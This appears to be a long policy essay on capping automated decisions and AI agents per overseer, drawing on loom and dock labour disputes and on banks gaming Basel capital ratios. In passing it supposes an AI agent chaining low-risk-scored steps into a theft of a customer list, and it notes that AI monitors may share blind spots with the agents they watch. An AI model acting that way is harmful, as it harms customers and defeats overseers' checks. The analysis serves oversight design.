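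Both sides could have been partly right. Putnam's 78 looms would have been no more work than 26 if other workers had taken over two thirds of what he did at each loom, but 50% more work if they had taken over only half. To measure his workload, an inspector would have had to time his remaining tasks and count the broken threads, and repeat this whenever the mill changed its yarn, cloth or speed.

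A South Carolina legislative committee investigated a wave of strikes in 1929 and sided with the workers. It blamed poor living conditions in the mill villages and efficiency measures that "put more work on the employees than they can do", according to South Carolina Public Radio's *"S" is for Stretch-Out* (2019). The committee did not have to decide how many looms were acceptable. The federal government took up that harder question after 1933, when it approved a code of wages, hours and working conditions for the cotton industry, but workers complained that mills kept increasing their loads. In September 1934, about 400,000 textile workers across the country went on strike, with the stretch-out among their main grievances.

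The strike ended after three weeks, when a board appointed by President Roosevelt proposed a compromise. Time's *Workings of Peace* reports that the board recommended no change in hours or wages. It proposed freezing workloads temporarily while experts worked out a permanent system. The freeze needed no national number because it compared each mill only with its own earlier practice, but it also locked in any existing overload.

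The freeze was due to end on February 1, 1935, but the day before, the National Industrial Recovery Board's *Amendment to Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1935) extended it until one month after the experts reported. In May a North Carolina newspaper reported that a "textile tribunal" had found no general abuse of labor, according to the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*. Two weeks later the Supreme Court struck down the industrial codes in a poultry case, so no permanent federal workload standard took effect.

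Unions later wrote workload limits into their contracts with individual companies. Wood (2012) finds that Southern mill workers valued these clauses as a defense against the return of the stretch-out. A contract for one mill can set limits that suit its looms and yarn, which a national code could not easily do. But these contracts protect workers only where they have a union.

### Who may work a new machine

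The British engineering dispute of 1897–98 was more about who would work the machines than how many each person would run. New machine tools, such as semi-automatic lathes, let employers give less skilled workers jobs that had required years of training. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, the main union of skilled engineers, wanted its own members to run these machines at the skilled rate. In some workshops, members also refused to run more than one machine at a time.

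In July 1897, after the union demanded an eight-hour day in London, a federation of employers began locking union members out of workshops across the country. The employers made control of the workshop a central issue, and the union gave in after about six months. The settlement of January 1898 let employers decide who would work their machine tools and under what conditions.

A ratio alone would not have given the engineers what they wanted, because an employer could have met a limit of one machine per person by hiring an untrained worker at a lower wage for each machine. A limit on AI agents per overseer has the same weakness unless it also sets qualifications for the overseer.

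### Two bargains on the docks

Work rules for dockers on the Pacific coast of the United States restricted the weight of each load, set minimum numbers of workers for many jobs and sometimes required dockers to handle the same cargo twice. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, their union, the ILWU, gave up or relaxed many of these rules in return for payment, so that employers could use new machines and methods.

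In return, employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund. The fund paid for early retirement and lump sums, and guaranteed fully registered dockers a minimum income if machines left them short of work. Employers also promised not to lay these dockers off. Dockers without full registration, who had less say in the deal, did not get the same protection.

Cargo volumes grew so much in the 1960s that the union's members never needed the income guarantee. But shipping containers then removed much more work than the old rules had protected. In 1971 and 1972 the dockers struck for more than four months in total, partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

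The deal could work because the dockers who lost the protection of the rules also received most of the money. This would not be true of a limit meant to protect loan applicants from careless automation. If a bank paid its overseers to accept twice as many AI agents each, the overseers might be satisfied, but any mistakes would harm the applicants.

Dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts kept more of their limits on automation. Their union, the ILA, went on strike for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises wages by about 62% over its term and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. It permits more semi-automated cranes, but the port employer must add a union job for each additional semi-automated rail-mounted crane, a type that stacks containers with little human help.

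If a terminal buys ten such cranes and one operator can manage five, it needs two more operators but has to create ten jobs. It still has to create ten jobs if better software later lets one operator manage all ten cranes. This requirement protects jobs effectively, even if eight of the ten new workers never monitor a crane, but it would be a wasteful way to ensure that someone watches the cranes.

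### When the limits held

Looms and cranes are easy to count because they are large, stay in one place and look much like others of their type. Anyone who walked through a weaving shed could see how many looms each weaver had. Speed and yarn quality were harder to check, and employers in Lancashire and South Carolina faced complaints about them. The number of AI agents would also be hard to check.

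Unions could see when a mill broke the four-loom limit, but they could not always stop it. In July 1931 a mill in the village of Read reopened with six looms per weaver and pay below the agreed rates. The local union expelled the 60 members working there, but it had no other jobs to offer them. At another mill, 20 weavers walked out over a similar change, and the owners soon filled 12 of their places. The limit had depended on weavers being able to refuse extra looms, and high unemployment made it much harder to refuse. A legal cap would depend less on the courage of individual workers, but a government would have to pay inspectors and keep enforcing the cap when companies were failing.

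Most of these limits were about pay, jobs and effort. Weavers did not claim that running four looms gave them a say in what the mill produced, and the dockers' rules did not let them decide where cargo went. The gradual-disempowerment argument is still some reason to value such limits, since workers whom an employer needs can threaten to strike. But this leverage depends more on how many people are still employed than on how closely each one watches a machine.

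Weavers had one task that resembled oversight, noticing faults before they ruined the cloth. Mills had to sell the cloth, so they had their own reason not to overload weavers so much that too many faults went unnoticed. In Bessen's model, giving a weaver more looms eventually leaves more of them idle, so a mill would stop adding looms even without a union. An insurer may have no such reason to limit the number of AI agents per overseer, because a wrongly refused claim saves it money unless the customer complains.

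## Weighting decisions by what is at stake

A share cap that counts every decision once treats a wrongly refused insurance claim like a wrongly blocked spam message. Lawmakers could correct this with stakes weights, numbers that make a decision count for more when more harm or value depends on it. The cap would then apply to the weighted share:

weighted automated share = sum of the weights of automated decisions ÷ sum of the weights of all decisions

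Suppose a bank's software approves 1,000,000 card payments and decides 100 of 1,000 mortgage applications, while staff decide the other 900. If each card payment has a weight of 1, the result depends on the weight of a mortgage:

| Weight of a mortgage | Automated weight | Total weight | Automated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (a plain count) | 1,000,100 | 1,001,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,100,000 | 2,000,000 | 55% |
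| 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 11,000,000 | 18% |

Under a cap of 60%, the bank would be in breach at a mortgage weight of 799 and compliant at 800, with the same software and staff. The weighted share always lies between 10%, the automated share of mortgages, and 100%, the automated share of card payments. The weight determines where in that range it falls, so whoever sets the weight largely decides whether the bank complies.

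The formula also assumes that either software or a person makes each decision. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) instead treats delegation as a fraction from 0 to 1, which is the weight given to an AI recommendation when it is averaged with one from an independently validated process. If the AI suggests lending $300,000, the other process suggests $200,000 and the fraction is 0.7, the bank lends $270,000. A cap could count that decision as 70% automated. This method works for amounts but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

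### What a weight could measure

A regulator could base the weights on something the bank can measure. With invented figures, three such bases give these results:

| Basis | Card payment | Mortgage | Weight of a mortgage | Automated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money involved | $50 | $300,000 | 6,000 | 23% |
| Time to correct a mistake | 10 minutes | 60 days | 8,640 | 19% |
| People affected | 1 | 3 | 3 | 99.7% |

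Money is the easiest basis for weighting, because the bank already records the amount of every payment and loan. The bank would gain nothing by splitting a decision into smaller ones, because the total amount would stay the same. But the amount is a poor guide to harm. The bank can sell the house if a borrower stops paying, so it would rarely lose the full $300,000. When it refuses a mortgage, it risks none of that money, but the applicant may lose a home. Weighting by money also makes decisions about rich people count for more than those about poor people.

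Harm to the person affected is closer to what most supporters of a cap care about. To measure it, the bank would have to find out what happened to the people it turned away, such as whether they found another lender or lost a deposit, and banks have little reason to stay in touch with them. Even with that information, someone would have to decide how many blocked payments are as bad as one lost home.

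Weights based on reversibility need records of how long mistakes take to correct and what that costs. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 actions by AI agents appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which nobody can take back but usually matters little. A reversible mistake can still do lasting damage if nobody notices it. A bank can reopen a wrongly refused application, but it probably won't unless the applicant complains or an auditor finds the error.

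Counting the people affected works best for decisions such as closing a school, where the authority has a list of pupils. But it gives a slight annoyance to a million people more weight than an error that ruins one person. There is also no clear point at which to stop counting, since a refused mortgage affects the applicant's family, the seller of the house and perhaps the seller's next purchase.

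A decision's effect on later decisions is the hardest basis to measure, but it may matter most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful role left to people was setting the direction. People would have made only a tiny share of the decisions by a plain count, but the direction they set affected every experiment.

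To weight a decision by its influence, a company would need to record which later decisions relied on it. It could also easily count the same stakes twice. Suppose each mortgage has a weight of 1,000, and the board's lending policy gets the combined weight of the 1,000 mortgages it governs. The policy then adds 1,000,000 to the human total, and the bank's automated share falls from 55% to 37%. The bank could lower the share to 28% by splitting the policy into two documents, each with the full weight.

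### Stakes that appear only afterwards

Weights have to be set before anyone knows how a decision will turn out. A blocked $50 payment is usually a nuisance, but it is much worse for a customer trying to buy medicine late at night. Suppose one card payment in 10,000 matters 10,000 times as much as the rest. The average weight of a card payment then rises from 1 to about 2. That may be a fair weight for the whole class, but the bank can't use it to work out which payment a person should look at.

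A regulator that waited to weight decisions by how they turned out might not have the final share for 2026 until the 2050s, because a mortgage can run for 30 years. It would also give a low weight to a reckless decision that happened to turn out well.

Another option is to have a model estimate the stakes of each decision as it is made. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated the risk of each agent action from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (potentially substantial harm). Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. These scores are useful for finding risky activity, but they would make poor weights, because the scale ranks actions by risk but doesn't show that a 10 is ten times as important as a 1. Even if a mortgage got the maximum of 10 and a card payment got 1, the bank's automated share would be 99.1%, almost the same as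 in a plain count.

Anthropic could rate only single actions, because it had no reliable way to connect them into sequences. If an agent copies a customer list, opens an email account and sends a file, each step might get a low score even though together they are a serious theft. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the actions were real, and it thinks many of the riskiest were tests. Privacy rules kept its researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. If a cap used such scores, a model would set the weights that determine how much work models may do, so outside auditors would need the access these researchers lacked.

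### Small decisions that fail together

Adding up weights makes sense only if the decisions are largely independent. Suppose the card model wrongly blocks one payment in 1,000 and its errors are unrelated. It will almost always block between 900 and 1,100 payments in a million by mistake. Now suppose the model normally makes no errors but has a one in 1,000 chance of receiving a faulty update that makes it block all million payments. The average number of errors is again 1,000, and the weighted share is the same in both cases.

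The second model is much more dangerous, because a million simultaneous failures do more than a million times the harm of one. A customer whose payment fails can usually pay with another card or in cash, but when every payment fails at once, shops run out of change and drivers can't buy fuel.

A regulator could give extra weight to decisions when one model makes many of them. For example, it could raise the number of card payments a model handles to the power of 1.2, which would give a million payments a combined weight of about 16 million. However, the exponent would be a guess. Also, if two banks bought software from different suppliers without knowing that both products ran on the same model, neither could calculate its share correctly.

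A simpler rule would limit the fraction of a country's card payments that any one model may decide. The regulator would still have to learn which products share a model, but it would not need an exponent. Having a second AI system check the first may not solve the problem. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they monitor.

### Tiers instead of weights

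Tiers avoid some of these problems because they need only a ranking. A regulator can put mortgages in a higher tier than card payments if it believes mortgages matter more, without estimating whether they matter 800 or 8,000 times as much.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes three tiers based on risk. AI could make low-risk decisions on its own, such as those in data entry. It could propose decisions on moderate-risk matters such as content moderation, with mandatory human supervision. In high-risk operations such as robotic surgery, it could only support the people who decide. The proposal is vague about how much supervision the middle tier needs. TikTok filed 169 million moderation decisions in half a year, so supervision there can hardly mean that a person looks at each one.

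The EU's AI Act is the best-known legal example of tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal or no risk. The Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, which would cover the bank's mortgage model, but it exempts software that detects financial fraud, so a card model that only looked for fraud would not be high-risk. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

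The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. It did not change the Annex III list. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

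Article 7 of the EU AI Act shows how a regulator can use a ranking. The European Commission may add a use in one of the eight areas to the high-risk list if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can avoid the outcome and how easily it can be reversed. These factors are close to the bases for weights described above, but the Commission does not have to turn them into a number. The article also settles one dispute about reversibility by always treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as hard to reverse.

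Tiers work poorly at their boundaries. The credit model is high-risk and the fraud model isn't, even though a person refused a $500 loan may borrow elsewhere, while a person whose payments are blocked may be unable to pay the rent. Companies also have a reason to argue that their systems belong in a lower tier. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Act exempts listed uses if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work already completed by a person. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, a system that produces a specific recommendation also can't be exempted as merely preparatory. The bank therefore couldn't move its mortgage model to a lower tier by having staff confirm the results.

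The Act requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it does not limit the share of decisions they can make. A cap could use the same high-risk list, but the Act classifies whole systems by their purpose, so a $50,000 mortgage and a $5 million one fall in the same tier.

Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, a government agency can settle claims for injury or damage that its employees caused, but it generally needs written approval from the Attorney General or a designated official to pay more than $25,000. This limit is easy to check, but Congress set it in 1966 and prices have risen about tenfold since, so it now applies to claims worth much less in real terms. The Attorney General may let agencies settle larger claims alone and has done so for several agencies. The Justice Department also requires agencies to consult it about smaller claims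 that could affect later decisions, either by raising a new point of law or by determining the outcome of a larger claim.

### Separate caps for each class

A cap on a single weighted total lets a company automate more of its important decisions if people handle enough trivial ones, much as banks learned to exploit the risk weights in their capital rules. Suppose the cap is 60% and a mortgage has a weight of 1,000. The bank in the example could automate 200 of its 1,000 mortgages. If it paid staff to click "approve" on 400,000 card payments, it could automate 600 mortgages. At two seconds per click, the approvals would take one employee less than six weeks.

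With separate caps, the regulator could let software approve every card payment but decide at most 20% of mortgages, so the bank would gain nothing by having staff click through card payments. The regulator would still have to justify the 20%, but it could use evidence about mortgages, such as how often software and staff make mistakes, and wouldn't have to decide how many card payments should count as much as one mortgage.

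Money is a more reasonable weight within one class, where the decisions are alike. If the 100 automated mortgages averaged $1 million and the other 900 averaged $200,000, software would decide 10% of the mortgages but 36% of the money. A regulator could cap both figures, so the bank couldn't leave only its smallest loans to staff.

For the most serious decisions, the cap could be zero. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report which decisions they always leave to people, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. The list would include decisions that could have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong. Companies would also report every case in which an AI agent made such a decision anyway. A cap of zero requires no weights or totals, and a single violation shows that it has failed. Measures of volume, by contrast, are already near their maximum.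 The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier-Stokes problem generated 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person at least 3,500 years to read full-time. Any share based on that volume would be close to 100%, regardless of who made the important choices.

Separate caps do not limit the total amount of automation, because a company can still automate more decisions in classes that have no cap. A regulator could add capped classes, but each new boundary would give companies another chance to relabel decisions. For example, if mortgages had a cap and business loans did not, a bank might encourage self-employed customers to buy their homes through a company.

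## How banks worked around capital ratios

Banks have been subject to a weighted limit since 1988, when an international committee of regulators in Basel, Switzerland, agreed on the first common rules for bank capital. Capital is the money that a bank's shareholders have put in or left in the business, not money the bank has borrowed. A bank with €100 of loans and €8 of capital can lose €8 before it is unable to repay everyone it owes. But capital is a relatively expensive source of funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* explains, so banks have a reason to need as little of it as possible. Economists have measured in unusual detail how banks reduced the amount they needed.

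### The ratio

The rule compares a bank's capital with its assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight:

capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (value of each asset × its risk weight)

At a minimum ratio of 8%, a €100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50 and requires €4 of capital. With a weight of 15%, the same loan requires €1.20. A bank with €1 billion of capital could make €25 billion of such loans at a 50% weight and about €83 billion at 15%.

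A minimum capital ratio of 8% allows a bank at most €12.50 of risk-weighted assets per euro of capital. This is like an overseer ratio, with weighted assets in place of agents and capital in place of overseers. A bank over the limit can raise capital or hold fewer assets, as regulators want, but it can also reduce the weights assigned to its assets.

### Riskier loans at the same weight

The 1988 agreement, Basel I, sorted assets into broad classes with risk weights of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100%. Critics soon objected that riskier assets within a class earned more but required no more capital, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) recount in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Suppose a bank could lend €100 to a solid company at 4% interest or to a shaky one at 7%. Both loans had a weight of 100% and required €8 of capital, so the shaky company would pay the bank €3 more interest a year with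 no change in the bank's reported ratio.

That argument is about incentives, and Behn and colleagues did not measure how far banks acted on them. They also cite the economist Viral Acharya, who argues that low risk weights made mortgage-backed securities so attractive to banks that the securities became a danger to the whole financial system. If he is right, the low weights increased the risk they were supposed to measure.

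### Optimistic models

The next agreement, Basel II, was meant to fix this by tying each weight more closely to the risk of the particular loan. From 2007, banks could estimate that risk with their own models if a supervisor approved them. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied did so, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans in the sample.

German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a large bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. This created something close to an experiment, because some companies had borrowed from two such banks, one whose capital requirement for the loan depended on its own estimate and one whose requirement did not. Both banks were estimating the probability that the company would default within a year, so their estimates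 should have been similar.

For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default was 22% to 29% lower where it determined the capital requirement than where it did not. For a typical borrower, this lowered the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the loans their models covered.

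The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew the loans were risky. Their estimates were also most optimistic where they had the most to gain, such as when they were short of capital. The gap came mainly from new loans. The estimate for an existing loan did not change noticeably when the loan moved to the new rules, so the banks don't seem to have simply marked down their old figures. Behn and colleagues think that the banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not allege fraud.

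Supervision did not stop banks from working around the ratios. Supervisors approved a model only after a bank had used it for at least three years, and the bank had to validate it every year afterwards. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and no supervisor could check every choice in them.

Trading desks offer a more direct test, because a bank finds out the same day whether it has lost more than it expected. Under the Basel rules, banks report a "value at risk", a loss they should exceed on only one trading day in 100, or 0.63 times a quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly figures from large American, European and Canadian institutions for 2002 to 2013. These institutions exceeded their value at risk an average of 0.09 times a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 times during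 it. The average for the whole period was 0.54, close enough to the expected 0.63 to make the reporting look honest.

Market turmoil explains some of that increase, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable reports.

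Regulators penalized breaches by raising the multiplier they applied to a bank's reported value at risk to set its capital requirement. Begley and colleagues list multipliers that range from 3 for up to four breaches in the past year to 4 for ten or more, with 3.75 for eight. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is €100 million, so it should hold €300 million of capital, but it reports €80 million and holds €240 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about eight breaches in a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75 and returns the requirement to €300 million.

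The penalty therefore cancels the saving, but up to a year late. A bank in trouble may welcome the delay, because capital is hardest to raise when trouble starts. The fifth breach also brought closer scrutiny and extra compliance costs. Banks that had just crossed that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues explain that those banks had already incurred many of the costs and had less to lose from further breaches.

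### Loans that left the balance sheet

A bank could also move assets to a company that the capital rules treated as separate. Before the crisis, many large banks set up "conduits", which borrowed for 30 days or less to buy loans and securities that ran for three to five years. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied all conduits from 2001 to 2009 and found that their outstanding debt doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

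Investors lent to conduits because the banks behind them promised to repay the debt if the conduits couldn't. If a bank's promise held whatever happened to the assets, regulators required as much capital as if the bank still owned them. Most banks instead gave a "liquidity guarantee", which lapsed if the assets were in default. Regulators required at most a tenth as much capital for this, so a loan that needed €8 of capital on the bank's own books needed no more than €0.80 in a conduit. But the contracts defined default so narrowly that the debt almost always fell due before the guarantee could lapse.

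The banks had kept nearly all of the risk, which became clear when investors stopped lending to conduits in August 2007. Investors with a liquidity guarantee all got their money back, and only 2.5% of the conduits' debt had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, depending on how much value the assets had lost.

Banks with little capital relative to their total assets used these guarantees more. Use of the guarantees was much less closely linked to the official, risk-weighted capital ratio, as would be expected if conduits let banks keep that ratio steady while their real capital cushion shrank. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the capital discount, set up no conduits, which suggests that closing the gap in the rules was enough to prevent the workaround.

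### Smaller on reporting days

The investment bank Lehman Brothers shrank its balance sheet for about a week at the end of each quarter by using a version of the repurchase agreement, or repo. In a repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back. This is in effect a loan, and the securities normally stay on the borrower's books. In its version, called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and recorded the deal as a sale.

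Lehman then used the cash to pay off other debts, so its assets and debts appeared smaller. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again and bought the securities back. It did this with $38.6 billion of securities at the end of 2007 and about $50 billion in each of the next two quarters. It did not tell investors. Lehman's financial controller saw no purpose in the deals except to shrink the balance sheet, and warned two successive chief financial officers about them. The firm collapsed in September 2008.

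Lehman wanted to improve its net leverage, which rating agencies and investors were watching closely, rather than its Basel ratio. Net leverage divides assets, with some exclusions, by shareholders' capital. It uses no risk weights, but this simplicity did not prevent manipulation. In invented figures, a firm with $400 billion of assets and $25 billion of capital has a ratio of 16, and moving $50 billion off its books for a week lowers that to 14.

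### The repairs

After the crisis, regulators added a leverage ratio to the Basel rules as a backstop. It divides capital by total assets without risk weights, and the international minimum is 3%. Ignoring small differences in what each rule counts as capital, the two compare as follows:

| €100 of | Risk weight | Capital under the 8% weighted rule | Capital under the 3% unweighted rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
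| Safe government bonds | 0% | None | €3 |
| Loans with a low model-based weight | 15% | €1.20 | €3 |
| Loans with a middling weight | 50% | €4 | €3 |
| Loans with the full weight | 100% | €8 | €3 |

A bank has to satisfy both the risk-weighted rules and the leverage ratio for its assets as a whole, so an optimistic risk model stops saving capital once the leverage ratio requires more than the risk-weighted rules do. This was a serious constraint in the United States, where the leverage rules required the largest banks to hold 99% as much capital as the risk-weighted rules did, according to the agencies' figures in Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). Regulators eased the leverage rules in November 2025, and the figure fell to about 77%.

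Another repair, the "output floor", limits how much a bank can gain from its models. Model-based requirements can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains. If the standard weights require €8 billion and a bank's models give €4 billion, the bank needs €5.8 billion. Optimistic models can still lower its requirement, but by at most 27.5%.

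American regulators included the floor in a 2023 proposal that they later withdrew. Their March 2026 proposal goes further in one respect by stopping large banks from using their own models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or computer failures). It would still allow models for trading, but without the floor, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*.

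The rules for lending also leave banks some discretion. A loan to a company gets a favorable weight of 65% if the bank's own system rates the company as investment grade. According to Debevoise, banks must also use these ratings in their own business decisions and have them independently validated every year against outside information. These conditions are sensible, but the German banks had to meet similar ones.

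The obvious way to counter tricks on reporting dates is to use averages. The 2026 proposal would base parts of an extra capital charge for the eight largest American banks on daily or monthly averages instead of a snapshot on December 31. If a bank moves $50 billion off its books for the last ten days of a 90-day quarter, its snapshot falls by $50 billion but its daily average falls by only $5.6 billion. The proposal would also raise the charge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so a bank would gain less by staying just below a step.

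In stress tests, regulators make some of the estimates that banks would otherwise make themselves. The Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and bases part of that bank's capital requirement on the result. On September 30, 2026, its board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve wants to make the test more transparent and the requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). But greater transparency also lets banks prepare for the particular recession in the test.

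The final American rules implementing a 2017 international agreement are nearly ready. On December 1, 2026, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*. Regulators expected the 2023 version of the rules to raise capital requirements by 16% and a 2024 version to raise them by 9%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Together with the new surcharge and the stress test changes, the 2026 version would lower them by 4.8%. The three estimates cover somewhat different banks and rules, but banks evidently reduced their requirements by lobbying as well as through workarounds.

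A ratio that banks can game may still restrain them. The 4.8% cut would leave the nine largest American banking groups with a capital requirement of about $818 billion. The OCC (2026), one of the agencies behind the proposal, expects capital to remain substantially higher than before the crisis. Stricter demands from investors may explain part of the increase since then, but the rule probably has some effect too, since banks work so hard to avoid and change it.

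### Simple rules or precise ones

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, argued in a 2012 speech that regulators had responded to complexity with more complexity and should simplify instead. He thought simple rules could work better than elaborate ones when the future is uncertain, just as a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. Among large banks in the financial crisis, a plain leverage ratio had been better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing those that failed from those that survived. A simple rule also gives banks fewer parameters to adjust. Behn and colleagues think their results support this view.

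The main objection to an unweighted rule is that it encourages risk. Under a 3% leverage ratio, €100 of government bonds and €100 of loans to shaky companies both require €3 of capital, so a bank close to the limit has a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans. Basel I had the same flaw within each of its five risk classes, and a leverage ratio puts all assets in a single class. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*, reports Bowman as saying that banks used the extra room to hold more government bonds after the United States eased its leverage rules. One would expect this if the old rules had discouraged banks from holding safe assets.

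Using both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted ratio is better than choosing one, because a bank that evades one tends to be constrained by the other. Understating risk doesn't improve its leverage ratio, and replacing safe assets with risky ones raises its risk-weighted assets if the weights are roughly right. But two rules cost more to administer, and neither would have revealed a Repo 105 deal.

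### The same methods under a limit on AI

A company could get around a cap on AI agents per overseer in the same way banks got around Basel I. Once at its limit, it could move its agents from sorting email to approving payments, which earns or saves more per agent. The ratio would stay the same, but the agents could do more damage. Separate limits for each kind of work would help, but the company could still give its agents the riskiest cases within each kind.

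The German results suggest how much companies might understate the stakes of automated decisions if they set their own weights. In the earlier example, a bank's software approved a million card payments and decided 100 of 1,000 mortgages, under a cap of 60% on the weighted automated share. If the fair weights are 1 for a card payment and 600 for a mortgage, the automated share is 66%, which breaches the cap. If the bank underestimates the stakes of a card payment by 25%, about as much as the German banks underestimated defaults, the share falls to exactly 60%.

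The German study also suggests two ways to detect this. A regulator could give the same sample of decisions to several companies, including some that the cap doesn't affect, and compare their estimates. It could also look for the equivalent of the high interest rates. A company that reports low stakes but buys expensive insurance against errors in the same decisions probably doesn't believe its own weights.

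A company could do the equivalent of Repo 105 by adding overseers only for the day it reports. Suppose it has 1,000 agents and 20 overseers, and borrows 80 people from other departments on the last day of each quarter. It reports ten agents per overseer but has 50 on every other day. If it had to use the daily average number of overseers over a 90-day quarter, the reported figure would be about 48. But an average would still let the company have plenty of overseers in the daytime and none at night. A bank's spare capital on Monday may make up for a shortage on Tuesday if no losses arrive in between, but an overseer can't stop something an agent did eight hours ago. The limit would have to apply at every moment, with random checks of who is at work.

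An even closer counterpart to the conduits would be an insurer near its limit that paid an affiliate to settle claims with the affiliate's own agents, and promised to cover the cost of any mistakes. The insurer's count of agents would fall, but machines would still decide its customers' claims and it would still bear the risk. Acharya and colleagues judged the conduits by who took the losses. A regulator could similarly count an agent toward the limit of any company that is bound by the agent's decisions or pays for its errors. Using the affiliate would then not lower the insurer's count. This rule would be harder to enforce if the affiliate were abroad.

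### Where banks are easier to regulate

All of these methods worked in an industry that is much easier to measure than AI. Banks have audited accounts, and every loan has a value in euros or dollars, so a regulator can add a mortgage to a credit card debt without first deciding how to compare them. Risk weights adjust amounts that already share a unit, whereas stakes weights would have to supply the unit, because a refused loan and a blocked payment don't have one in common.

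Bank records can also be checked against other records. When a bank lends to a company, the debt appears in the company's accounts too, and Germany's central bank keeps a register of large loans, which Behn and colleagues used to find companies that had borrowed from two banks. Usually no one outside a company keeps a matching record of its decisions. Regulators could require detailed logs from AI agents, perhaps more detailed than any bank's files, but the company would supply those logs and would have a reason to distort them.

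Mistakes about risk eventually cost a bank money, and outsiders can count the defaults and trading losses. Economists used those counts to discover that banks' reports were too optimistic. Wrongly refused insurance claims often produce no comparable record. A regulator could copy the penalty for trading losses by setting a stricter limit for companies whose agents make more errors than predicted, but it would first have to pay people to look for the errors.

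## Taxing automation or capping its quantity

Bank capital rules make some loans more expensive than others without forbidding any particular loan. A government could treat automation similarly by taxing automated decisions and letting companies choose how many to make. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when setting a price, as a tax does, works better than fixing a quantity. Economists still use his result to compare pollution taxes with pollution limits.

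### Weitzman's comparison

Weitzman describes the regulated good as something desirable, such as clean air instead of pollution. The equivalent here is work still done by people. Its benefits include institutions' continued dependence on people, and its cost is the money firms would save by automating it. The best amount is the point where one more unit of human work costs as much as it is worth. A government that knew all the costs and benefits could reach this amount with either a cap or a tax on automation.

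The two methods give different results when the government misjudges the costs. Suppose AI improves faster than expected, so keeping people becomes relatively expensive. Under a cap, firms keep the same amount of human work and bear the extra cost. Under a tax, they automate more, which saves them money but leaves less work with people. Weitzman's formula weighs these effects against each other:

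advantage of a tax = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, the cost of keeping one more unit of work in human hands. C″ is positive and measures how steeply marginal cost rises as firms keep more human work. B″ is negative and measures how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. A tax is better if the result is positive, and a cap is better if it is negative.

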